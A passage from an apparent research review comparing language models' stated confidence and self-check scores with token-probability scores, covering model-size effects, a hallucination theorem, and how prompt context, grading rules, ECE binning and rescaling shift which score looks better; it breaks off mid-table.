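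Shen also tested which models could be trusted to answer alone if no more than 20% of their accepted answers were allowed to be wrong. The test used 200 marked questions to choose a cut-off and required a statistical guarantee that the error rate would stay within that limit. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set passed, all with the 7B or 14B Qwen model.

Larger size helped mainly by making the answers more accurate. In two of the three cases that met the error limit, the confidence score made little difference. The 7B and 14B models met the limit on ARC while accepting 93.3% and 99.8% of the questions, because they already answered enough of them correctly. Only the 14B model on TruthfulQA needed its confidence scores to meet the limit. It accepted 43.6% of the questions and got 14.2% of those wrong, compared with 21.5% of all the questions.

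Other studies also find that small models state uninformative confidence scores. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the highest possible confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), stated confidence was noticeably worse at ranking answers in small models and generally improved between Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-120B. Those two models come from different developers, though, so size may not be the only cause.

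### Stated confidence against token probability within families

Shen's study has no token probabilities, so it can't show how the lead changed. The largest study that can is *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Each model wrote a short explanation, an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The token score was the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities.

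Both scores came from the same response, so differences between them can't be due to different answers. But the model gave its confidence along with its answer, so the results may not apply to a Boolean self-check.

In the Llama 3.1 family, the lead of stated confidence grew with model size, from 0.060 for the 8B model to 0.073 for the 70B and 0.097 for the 405B. In the Qwen3 family, it did not grow steadily with size. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first, and the last column of the table gives the lead when they reasoned.

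| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability | Lead | Lead with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.526 | 0.570 | −0.044 | −0.194 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.584 | 0.616 | −0.032 | −0.100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.691 | 0.654 | +0.037 | −0.025 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.712 | 0.572 | +0.140 | −0.021 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.704 | 0.700 | +0.004 | −0.059 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.689 | 0.688 | +0.001 | −0.058 |

Without reasoning, stated confidence improved quickly with model size up to 8B and then stopped. Its lead over token probability peaked at 0.140 with the 8B model because that model's token probabilities ranked answers much worse than those of the 4B and 14B models. Token probabilities from a compressed version of the 8B model gave almost the same result, 0.571, so the poor ranking was probably a property of the model rather than an accident of one run.

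Reasoning reversed the comparison, putting token probability ahead of the self-check at every size in the table. It improved both scores in models of 1.7B and above, but improved token probability more. For Qwen3-8B, turning on reasoning changed the self-check's lead from +0.140 to −0.021 with the same parameters, a larger change than between the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1.

Other families mostly followed the Llama pattern. The lead rose from −0.001 to 0.087 between the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. It was 0.014 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.038 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.064 for the full GPT-4.1, which are presumably in order of size. For Qwen2.5 it rose from 0.019 at 3B to 0.068 at 14B, then fell to 0.040 at 32B. In all three families, the largest model had a larger lead than the smallest.

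Between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, stated confidence gained on token probability in ranking but fell behind it in calibration. The ECE of stated confidence dropped from 0.361 to 0.282, while that of token probability dropped from 0.366 to 0.215. In the Qwen3 family, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability at 8B (ECE of 0.320 against 0.363) but worse at 32B (0.228 against 0.149).

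Stated confidence also did not close its gap with repeated sampling as the models grew. Tao and colleagues drew ten more answers from each Qwen3 model and used the share that agreed with the original answer, which is a sampled label probability. This share had an AUROC of 0.628 for the 0.6B model, 0.734 for the 8B and 0.817 for the 32B. Stated confidence trailed it by 0.102, 0.022 and 0.128. The gap was widest for the 32B model, though results from the two smaller models alone would have suggested that stated confidence was about to overtake sampling.

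The results for the smallest models need particular caution. Tao and colleagues left out responses from which they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. This removed 17% of responses on average, but up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for Qwen3-0.6B. That model's results therefore describe only the questions on which it followed the instructions.

A third score in the same study shows how a model's failure to follow instructions can be mistaken for good judgement. Another model read each response, with the stated number removed, and rated how confident the wording sounded. This score had a higher AUROC for Qwen3-0.6B (0.763) than for Qwen3-32B (0.705). According to Tao and colleagues, small models often ignored the instructions, the rater scored those responses low, and many of them were wrong. The score therefore separated right answers from wrong ones even though the small model had not expressed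 any doubt.

### What parameter count can predict

Within a family, larger models usually have better self-checks and usually rank their answers better by stated confidence. The lead over token probability also tends to grow with size, but less consistently, depending on the questions and the prompt. In Phalod's two Qwen models, the lead grew on ARC, but on TruthfulQA there was a deficit that remained or grew.

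Across model families, size is a poor guide to how well these confidence scores work. On TruthfulQA, the self-checks of Ministral 3B and Gemma 4B differed by 14 AUROC points. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, the self-check was no better than guessing, even with Gemini. Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence had a lower selective AUC than sequence probability with Llama 3 70B but a higher one with Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same developer and number of parameters. The differences were only 0.014 and 0.007, so they may be noise. Either way, they don't show that 70 billion parameters are enough to give stated confidence the advantage.

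Models of the same size can differ in their training data, their post-training, and whether they reason before answering. Researchers may also run them differently. Phalod's code could compress the larger models to four bits per parameter to save memory, so the 7B and 8B models may have run at lower precision than the small ones.

Parameter count is also an ambiguous measure of size. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of its 32 billion. In Tao and colleagues' results without reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B had an AUROC of 0.733 with both confidence scores, higher than the 0.689 and 0.688 for Qwen3-32B. In both models, stated confidence did about as well as the other score.

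## Why judging an answer might depend on size more than scoring it

Pretraining directly teaches a language model to assign token probabilities, but a self-check requires additional steps. The model has to read the proposed answer, recognize that it is being asked to judge that answer, and recall any evidence against it. If small models are bad at these steps, their self-checks should be less reliable confidence scores than their token probabilities, and the gap should shrink as models get larger.

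Ramachandran and Sarawagi explain their SQL results in a similar way. They treat the product of token probabilities as a measure of how well a model generates and the self-check as a measure of how well it understands, and they suggest that the gap between the two widens in smaller models. They took the distinction from a study of much larger models.

### Generation and understanding

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to generate expert-like text without a matching ability to understand it. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common sense. The models wrote a response in one version of each task and picked the right response from a list in the other. On 10 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse at picking, and on seven of those, both models did.

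GPT-4 chose the right summary of an article every time when the other options were plainly off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were nearly right. In a separate test, the models often gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about passages they had written.

Because these results compare models with people, they show only that a model's judgement is weaker than one would expect from a person who writes as well, not that the model writes better than it judges. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, also suggest that the deliberately difficult options may explain the result. But West and colleagues built such options for only two of the 13 datasets.

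This study is weak evidence about SQL confidence scores. Writing good answers is different from giving right answers a higher probability than wrong ones, and the Llama models in the SQL study don't seem to have written the queries they scored. West and colleagues only hypothesised that the gap would be larger in smaller models, and Ramachandran and Sarawagi say they can't fully explain why the self-check did worse.

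### What a prompt adds to the task

Hu and Frank tested a more specific explanation, borrowed from research on children. A child may have the ability a test is meant to measure but fail because the question is confusing. Psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands.

In one study, researchers gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in two forms. To test word prediction, they measured the probability of a passage's last word, either directly or after asking the model which word was most likely to come next. To test grammar, they either compared the probabilities of two sentences or asked the model which sentence was more correct. Direct probabilities generally gave better results, but the advantage shrank as models grew. For the Pythia and OLMo families, the grammar prompt did little better than chance at every size tested.

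The same thing happened within a single model, the 7B OLMo, during training. Its direct word predictions soon levelled off at a high value, while its prompted ones kept improving for longer. The number of parameters stayed the same, so a model can get better at handling prompts without getting bigger.

This study best matches the proposed explanation of the size effect because it compares probability scoring with prompting in the same models. However, none of the models had been instruction-tuned, and instruction tuning should make prompts easier to follow. The tasks also did not test confidence in factual answers.

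### A theorem that favours judging

The opposing view is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. For example, recognising a name takes less knowledge than recalling it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalise this view mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

They define a task called is-it-valid, in which a classifier labels answers as valid or wrong. Half of the examples are valid answers from the training data, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are wrong answers drawn uniformly at random. The theorem then says:

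Generative error ≥ 2 × is-it-valid error − V/E − δ

Generative error is the chance that an answer sampled from the model is wrong. V is the largest number of valid answers that any question has, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration on answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. It is the difference between how often such answers occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training data.

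Suppose a base model has to give people's birthdays, and only dates count as answers. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is 1/364, or about 0.003. For half the people, the model gives the right date a probability of 1. For everyone else, it gives all 365 dates the same probability.

The theorem's classifier accepts a date if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. It therefore accepts the birthdays the model has learned and rejects everything else, including the right dates for the other half of people. Those dates make up a quarter of all the examples, so the is-it-valid error is 0.25. The table compares this model with an overconfident one that always gives the same wrong date for each person whose birthday it hasn't learned.

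| Quantity | Guesses evenly | Always gives one wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Generative error | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Is-it-valid error | 0.250 | 0.251 |
| V/E | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| δ | 0 | 0.500 |
| Lower bound on generative error | 0.497 | −0.001 |

The bound is almost exact for the first model but uninformative for the second, because an error rate can't be negative anyway. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, but Kalai and colleagues note that it may not stay small after post-training. The theorem is therefore least informative about overconfident models, which are the ones that most need checking.

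The first model makes half as many errors when it judges a date as when it produces one, even though it has no more information. In both tasks it has to guess for half of the people, and a random verdict is right half the time, while a random date is almost always wrong.

The correction V/E is also large when there are few options; with four options and one right answer, it is 1/3. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for this case that has neither correction. Under this bound, generative error is at least 1.5 times the error of the best classifier that applies a cut-off to the model's probabilities.

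### Why the theorem doesn't support self-checks

The classifier in the proof applies a cut-off to the probability the model assigns to an answer, so it uses a form of sequence probability rather than a self-check prompt. The theorem relates the errors the model makes when it writes answers to the errors of this classifier. It does not cover how the model would reply to "Is this answer correct?"

The examples also differ from those in a self-check, which usually deals with the model's own mistakes. In the second column of the table, the classifier accepts every wrong date that the model would give. Its overall error is only 0.251 because a randomly chosen wrong date is rarely the one the model would give. Even a low error rate wouldn't show that the confidence scores were calibrated, since the classifier only sorts answers into two groups.

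In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) nevertheless cite the theorem to support the Boolean self-check, which they use to train small models. For Llama 3.2 3B, the raw self-check was barely better calibrated than stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.161 against 0.170. Adjusting it for competing answers lowered the ECE to 0.065. They chose their four models because the adjusted self-check was better calibrated than stated confidence for those models, so the study can't show how common that advantage is.

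The two views are compatible because scoring answers by their probability may be easier than producing them, while judging them through a prompt adds other difficulties. *RankAlign* (2025) measures how closely the probability and prompt-based scores agree by correlating them across candidate answers, but a low correlation doesn't show which score is wrong.

### What small models gain from checking

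If self-checks need abilities that small models lack, small models should gain little from checking their own work. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on base models. Each model wrote 128 answers to each maths problem and checked them all. The researchers then measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers that passed.

Nearly every kind of check failed to help the smallest Qwen models and Llama 2 7B. When models wrote a justification and a score from 1 to 10, the gain as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gain showed no such trend. A Boolean self-check, based on the probability of the word "Correct", was less reliable and sometimes failed to help even Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

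Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, found a similar pattern on logic puzzles when they trained Gemma 3 models on the models' own verdicts. Accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4% for the 1B model and from 31.0% to 40.7% for the 4B model. They suggest that a model needs a minimum accuracy, around 30% on these puzzles, before its verdicts become useful. Another possible reason for the 1B model's small gain is that it wrote too few correct solutions for any check to find.

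At the other end of the scale, *UQ* (2025) reports that models' ability to check answers to very hard questions grows faster than their ability to produce them. Adding two more models made the trend noisier, and a model that was better at answering was not always better at checking.

These studies support the first half of the explanation, that models get better at checking answers as they become more capable. They don't compare self-checks with token probability, so they can't show that self-checks catch up.

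### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

If judging is easier, this should be clearest with facts a model has only partly learned, which it should recognise before it can recall them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this by teaching models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They used four model families, each with a small model of 3 to 4 billion parameters and a larger one of 11 to 14 billion.

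Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. At some points, verification was well above chance while generation was near zero, so the models had learned something that their answers didn't show. This is evidence against the idea that small models can't judge answers. The gap between verification and generation closed faster in the larger models, and it never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model.

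Davidson and colleagues describe three stages as a model's exposure to a fact increases. At first the model can neither verify nor produce the fact, then it can only verify it, and eventually it can do both. They found the same order in commercial models. When asked for scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of the right scores shown to it and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

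A self-check could be very useful in the middle stage, but the wrong answers came from the researchers rather than the model. Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a model's own mistakes may be harder for it to reject. This could help explain why most of Song and colleagues' models gained nothing from checking their own answers to factual questions.

The study also didn't measure the probability of the proposed answers. A model that can't yet produce a name may still give it a higher probability than the alternatives, in which case sequence probability would detect the same partial knowledge.

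### Mistakes that the answer and the check share

Neither view gives much reason to expect a self-check to catch a misconception that the model has learned as fact, because the model may affirm the wrong answer as readily as it wrote it. Kalai and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the training data contain no errors.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 additional samples. Mistakes that varied between samples were much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models than in smaller ones, but repeated mistakes were about as common or slightly more common. The table gives AUROC for separating right answers from each kind of mistake.

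| Model and questions | Repeated, token probability | Repeated, self-check | Varying, token probability | Varying, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SciQ | 0.633 | 0.625 | 0.819 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.624 | 0.684 | 0.846 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SciQ | 0.457 | 0.616 | 0.659 | 0.759 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.536 | 0.748 | 0.715 | 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SciQ | 0.548 | 0.529 | 0.752 | 0.674 |
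| Qwen2.5 14B, TriviaQA | 0.493 | 0.705 | 0.648 | 0.852 |
| Mistral 12B, SciQ | 0.586 | 0.660 | 0.735 | 0.763 |
| Mistral 12B, TriviaQA | 0.628 | 0.750 | 0.861 | 0.855 |

Both scores did worse on repeated mistakes than on varying ones in every case, but the self-check's drop was always smaller. The self-check beat token probability in six of the eight cases on repeated mistakes and in four on varying ones, so it seems to use some evidence that the answer's probability doesn't reflect. That evidence didn't increase with size between the two Qwen models, where the self-check's AUROC on repeated mistakes was lower for the 14B model on both question sets.

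A different model may be a better judge of such mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues haven't established why models repeat errors, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause.

Davidson and colleagues deliberately created a related problem by teaching a model a fact and then training it on a new answer to the same question. The model gave the new answer when generating text, but affirmed both answers when asked to verify them. None of the new training text said that the old answer was wrong. That omission may be one reason models endorse incompatible answers in self-checks, as they did in Matta and colleagues' study.

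### Evidence from inside small models

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of why a check fails. It studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on word problems that needed one simple addition. All four could calculate the sums perfectly. But if a solution said that 5 + 8 = 16 and then gave 16 as the final answer, the models had great difficulty spotting the error. Qwen2.5 1.5B succeeded on only about 12% of the test pairs.

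These models process text in a series of layers. The middle layers mostly checked whether the two numbers in the solution matched, and the correct sum became available only in later layers, too late for the check to use. Bertolazzi and colleagues copied information from a late layer of the Qwen model into an early one, which raised its accuracy by around 81 percentage points. The other models also improved.

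This intervention supports the idea that judging has its own requirements, at least for simple sums. It doesn't show that larger models meet them, because the study didn't include any. Training also mattered. On easier errors, where the two numbers didn't match, the ordinary 1.5B Qwen model was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 99% for a version of the same size trained for maths.

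Davidson and colleagues also intervened, by controlling which facts the models saw, so they have causal evidence that verification comes before generation for facts added by fine-tuning. Hu and Frank changed the form of the task while keeping each model fixed, which shows that prompting lowers performance. Their evidence that this drop is smaller in larger models comes from comparing existing models, which can differ in more than size.

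The claim that models generate better than they understand because they are trained to generate has not been tested in this way. West and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and the SQL results are only consistent with it. One test would be to train a small model further on judging queries, without making it any better at writing them, and see whether its self-check becomes as reliable as its sequence probability.

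## How measurement choices decide which score looks better

After a model has written "Canberra" and a confidence of 0.9, a researcher who wants the probability of "Canberra" has to choose what text comes before it. The choice affects that probability but not the 0.9. Kim and Kang measured how much this choice matters.

### The same answer after three prompts

Kim and Kang tested five open-weight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. Each model answered in a few words and stated a probability, using the one-guess prompt from Tian and colleagues. They then kept the answer, stated probability and correctness mark fixed, and computed the answer's length-normalised likelihood in three contexts.

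| Context | The user's message | Text just before "Canberra" in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | "What is the capital of Australia?" and the word "Answer:" | None |
| Answer slot | "What is the capital of Australia?" | "Answer:" |
| Generating prompt | A request for a short guess and its probability, then the question | "Guess:" |

The model generated its answer only in the third context. In each of the other two, the score is the probability the model would have assigned to that same answer. These are the averages over the 20 combinations.

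| Score | AUROC | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 | 0.444 |
| Token probability, bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 | 0.496 |
| Token probability, answer slot | 0.549 | 0.297 | 0.511 |
| Token probability, generating prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 | 0.392 |

After a bare question, stated confidence ranks the answers much better than token probability does. Token probability ranks the same answers better in the prompt that generated them, where its AUROC was higher in all 20 combinations. Rescaling the scores could not produce that change.

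The average ECE barely changed, which is misleading because the token score went from underconfident to overconfident by about the same average amount. The average score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 in the generating prompt. It was below the model's accuracy in 18 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 in the generating prompt.

Which error is smaller depends on the model's accuracy. At 30% accuracy, an average score of 0.149 is 15 points too low and one of 0.732 is 43 points too high. At 70% accuracy, the first is 55 points too low and the second only 3 points too high. In line with this, the generating prompt gave the better-calibrated token score in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50% and in none of those below 50%.

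### How often the winner changes

Using the generating prompt instead of the bare question changed the AUROC gap between the self-check score and sequence probability by 0.189 on average. That is larger than the average absolute gap with the bare question, which was 0.145. For ECE, the average change was 0.287 and the average absolute gap was 0.304. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 17 combinations for AUROC and 19 for ECE.

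The winner changed in 13 of the 20 combinations for AUROC. The intervals excluded zero in both contexts for eight of these, so the other five changes could be noise. The winner changed in eight combinations for ECE, and the intervals excluded zero in both contexts for all eight. The intervals aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons, but the AUROC change was consistent in direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

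Larger models showed the same effect. In Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and a 14B Ministral model, the AUROC gap changed by 0.202 to 0.295 on average, and every interval excluded zero. With the 72B model, the score with the higher AUROC changed with full support on two of the four question sets.

The effect was weaker in base models, where token AUROC was higher in the generating prompt for only nine of 20 combinations. However, some base models rarely followed the format. The base versions of Llama and Ministral gave usable replies to only 16% and 12% of questions.

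The effect of context nearly disappeared when the models saw the options and answered with a letter. Changing the context then changed the AUROC gap between the two scores by 0.043 on average, and never changed which score had the higher AUROC. The choice of context therefore matters mainly when models answer in their own words.

### Most of the effect comes from the instruction

The bare question and the generating prompt differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang added the parts of the prompt one at a time. The table gives the token score's AUROC when the answer follows "Answer:" or "Guess:".

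| Instruction | After "Answer:" | After "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

The largest gain came from telling the model to reply with only a short guess, an instruction that doesn't mention confidence. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the reply had little effect, widening the AUROC gap in favour of stated confidence from 0.134 to 0.153.

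A likely reason is that chat models tend to answer a plain question in a sentence, so "Canberra" is an unlikely start to the reply even if the model would almost never name another city. The average scores fit this explanation. With "Answer:" before the answer, the average was 0.185 for the question alone and 0.562 when the prompt also asked for only a short guess.

Asking for a probability hardly affected ranking after "Guess:", but it raised the average score from 0.663 to 0.732. Each edit's effect also depends on the order of the edits. The short-guess instruction added 0.173 to AUROC after "Answer:" but 0.109 after "Guess:".

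The description "we used a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence" is too vague. It fits both the question alone and the short-guess instruction, but switching between them changed which score had the better AUROC in three combinations and which had the better ECE in four. The intervals supported each of these changes.

The generating prompt may have done well only because the models had chosen their answers there. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, which the models wrote after the short-guess instruction. Token AUROC was again highest in the prompt that produced the answers, at 0.775. It was 0.730 in the confidence prompt and again far lower after the bare question, at 0.573.

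A system that decides whether to show its own answer should therefore use the probabilities it computed while generating that answer. This also takes the least compute, because computing them in another context requires another pass through the model.

Published comparisons measure the probability-based score in different prompt contexts. Of the 15 methods in the 12 studies Kim and Kang reviewed, nine took the score from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and six from one that did, though Kim and Kang had to infer the context in four cases. Ni and colleagues, who favoured token probability, used a prompt that also asked whether the model was certain, which is the context where token probability tends to do well. Tian and colleagues sampled their answers, so their study has no exact token score to repeat in another context. Different contexts could explain part of the disagreement between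 studies, but a review of 12 selected studies can't show how much.

### Strict graders, lenient graders and model graders

The comparison also depends on the rule for marking answers correct. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or was contained in one, ignoring case and punctuation. Switching to exact match lowered average accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7% on the three question sets where exact match was usable. It also changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 in the generating prompt.

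A little algebra explains the difference. Suppose stated confidence is always too high. After the bare question token probability is too low, so the gap between the two ECEs is roughly

(stated − accuracy) − (accuracy − token) = stated + token − 2 × accuracy

In the generating prompt both scores are too high, and accuracy cancels out:

(stated − accuracy) − (token − accuracy) = stated − token

A drop in accuracy of 0.106 should therefore widen the first gap by about 0.21 and leave the second unchanged, which is close to the observed result. Strict grading favours token probability when token probability is too low and stated confidence is too high. Strict grading changed the AUROC gap much less, by about 0.03 in either context.

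Graders that measure overlap with a reference text have a different bias. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight confidence methods under seven graders, and the order of the methods changed with the grader. Some common overlap measures penalise long answers, and so does sequence probability. A correct long answer can then get both a low confidence score and a mark of "wrong", which counts as a success for sequence probability. Under these graders, even answer length was competitive as a confidence score, but it came last when a language model did the grading.

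Santilli and colleagues recommend model graders because they agreed best with human graders on 450 answers, but warn against using the same model both to grade answers and to produce the confidence scores. Doing so could favor self-checks, because a model that wrongly accepts an answer in the check may accept it again as the grader.

In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) showed how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing a convenient grader. For each of 14 methods, they picked the grader that made it look best, then counted how often the method ranked among the top three.

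| Method | Average of several model graders | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability of the likeliest answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Boolean self-check | 0.250 | 0.375 |

The choice of grader improved the measured performance of token probability much more than that of the self-check, so a comparison that reports only one overlap measure is less trustworthy when it favors token probability than when it favors the self-check.

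Random grading mistakes don't favour either side, but they hide real differences. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a formula for a grader that errs with probability p:

Measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If 10% of the correctness labels are wrong at random, true AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.7 fall to 0.74 and 0.66. These figures are exact only when half the answers are right. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the same error rate means that half the answers marked wrong are actually right, and an AUROC of 0.8 falls to about 0.65. On a finite test, label errors can also change how the methods rank, as *MCQA-Eval* (2025) found when it added errors to the labels.

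One remedy is to compute AUROC separately with several model graders and average the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04 with one grader, and that using four graders roughly halved it. However, a small human check in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found automatic graders adequate for short answers but much less reliable for long ones.

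### Bins and confidence scales

The choice of ECE estimator mattered least in Kim and Kang's study. Three alternatives without fixed bins moved the gap by at most 0.027 on average, and only one changed the winner, in one combination. With anything from 5 to 50 bins, the context still changed the winner in eight combinations.

The choice of bins can matter more when two methods are close, because stated confidence clusters on a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins containing equal numbers of answers. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, found that bins with equal numbers of answers instead raised the ECE of Claude Fable 5.1 from 0.073 to 0.123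 and that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.075 to 0.156.

Bins that hold equal numbers of answers can give a higher or lower ECE than equal-width bins, because they split the crowded bin near 1, which never lowers ECE, and merge the sparse bins below it, which never raises ECE. Neither kind of bin therefore favours stated confidence in general, and a lead of a few hundredths may depend on which kind is used.

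Using ECE at all creates a clearer bias, because it favors scores that stay near the model's overall accuracy, like the constant 0.6 in the ten-answer example. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* gives a real case, on 842 questions of which small Qwen models got 28% right. Rescaled stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The rescaled confidence never went above 0.5 in nine of the ten groups of questions.

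The same study measured confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a decision to answer or pass. These formats correlated weakly with each other, from −0.07 to 0.25. Dai and Wang also lowered GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU from 0.082 to 0.054 by asking for a number from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100. Trying several prompts for stated confidence but only one version of token probability gives stated confidence an advantage.

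### Which likelihood, and whether to rescale it

A self-check can look strong because it is compared with a weak baseline. In Phalod's study, Llama 70B's self-check on Spider performed about as well as the product of the token probabilities, but it beat averaged likelihood (their geometric mean) by 22.4 points of AUROC. On Kapikiran and colleagues' medical questions, however, averaged likelihood was a stronger baseline than the product.

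Kim and Kang compared length-normalised likelihood with the probability of the first token alone. Switching between the two changed the ECE gap by about 0.06 and the AUROC gap by up to 0.07. They didn't test the product of the token probabilities.

The self-check often has a better ECE than sequence probability when raw scores are compared, because multiplying token probabilities, or reading them after a bare question, can make sequence probability far too low. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports these averages for instruction-tuned models on PopQA.

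| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood, raw | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Sequence likelihood, Platt scaling | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Boolean self-check, raw | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The self-check has a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than raw sequence probability, but it loses this advantage once sequence probability is rescaled. Rescaling doesn't change how the answers are ranked by confidence. Comparing a rescaled score with a raw one favors the rescaled score, so a fair comparison rescales both or neither.

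Rescaling doesn't remove the effect of context. Kim and Kang fitted an isotonic function to token scores from one of two contexts and applied it to the same answers in the other. The Brier score got worse in all 20 combinations, by an average of 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other.

### When the two scores describe different answers

Some comparisons compute token probability on the reference answer instead of the model's own answer. Kim and Kang found that this usually makes token probability look better at ranking. In the generating prompt, its average AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783, and the better-ranking score changed in seven of the 20 combinations. The reference answer's probability averaged 0.460 when the model was right and 0.105 when it was wrong. The averages for the model's own answers were much closer together, at 0.833 and 0.658. The reference answer is unavailable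 when a system is in use, so the improvement has no practical value.

Stated confidence also depends on which answer is being scored. Kim and Kang wrote different answers into the model's reply and had it add only a probability, much as in a probability self-check. On average, correct answers got just 0.056 more confidence than wrong answers that another model had given to the same questions. Both answers got the same confidence in 46% of these pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%.

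Spelling had a larger effect. On TriviaQA, the main form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, and plausible wrong answers got 0.019 more than that alternative. Wrong answers from unrelated questions averaged only 0.183, so a test that used obviously wrong answers would greatly overstate how well a self-check works.

Excluding answers can also make stated confidence look better. Ibrahim and Zaki found that DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number as its confidence on 55% of their items, apparently declining to estimate. They had to exclude these items, so its calibration results cover fewer than half of its answers.

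### What a fair comparison has to report

Kim and Kang end with a checklist. Together with the results on grading, rescaling and missing replies, it gives this minimum:

- the full prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer
- the full text before the answer when the researcher read its token probability, including the chat template and the point where the answer starts
- the rule for combining token probabilities
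- the prompt and scale for stated confidence or the self-check, and the source and exact wording of the answer it rates
- confirmation that both scores and the correctness label describe the same answer
- the grading rule or grading model, with its agreement with people on a sample
- a ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE, with the number and type of bins
- whether the scores are raw or rescaled, with the same treatment for both
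- the number of answers left out, and why
- an interval for the difference between the two scores, computed on the same answers

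## Correcting each score: rescaling, distractors and training

Correction can make almost any confidence score well calibrated on average, so the choice of score matters less for calibration than the raw results suggest. The choice still matters for ranking, because rescaling can't improve the order of the answers. Methods that do improve it need extra model calls for each question or training on marked answers.

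### Rescaling repairs the average

Hedna and colleagues rescaled the confidence scores of four small models on 2,000 questions, 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. They fitted each rescaling function on 1,600 marked answers and tested it on the other 400, rotating the groups until they had tested every answer. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B. The self-check in the last two rows also takes competing answers into account, as the next part explains.

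| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.170 | 0.292 | 0.510 | not given |
| Stated confidence, temperature scaling | 0.047 | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
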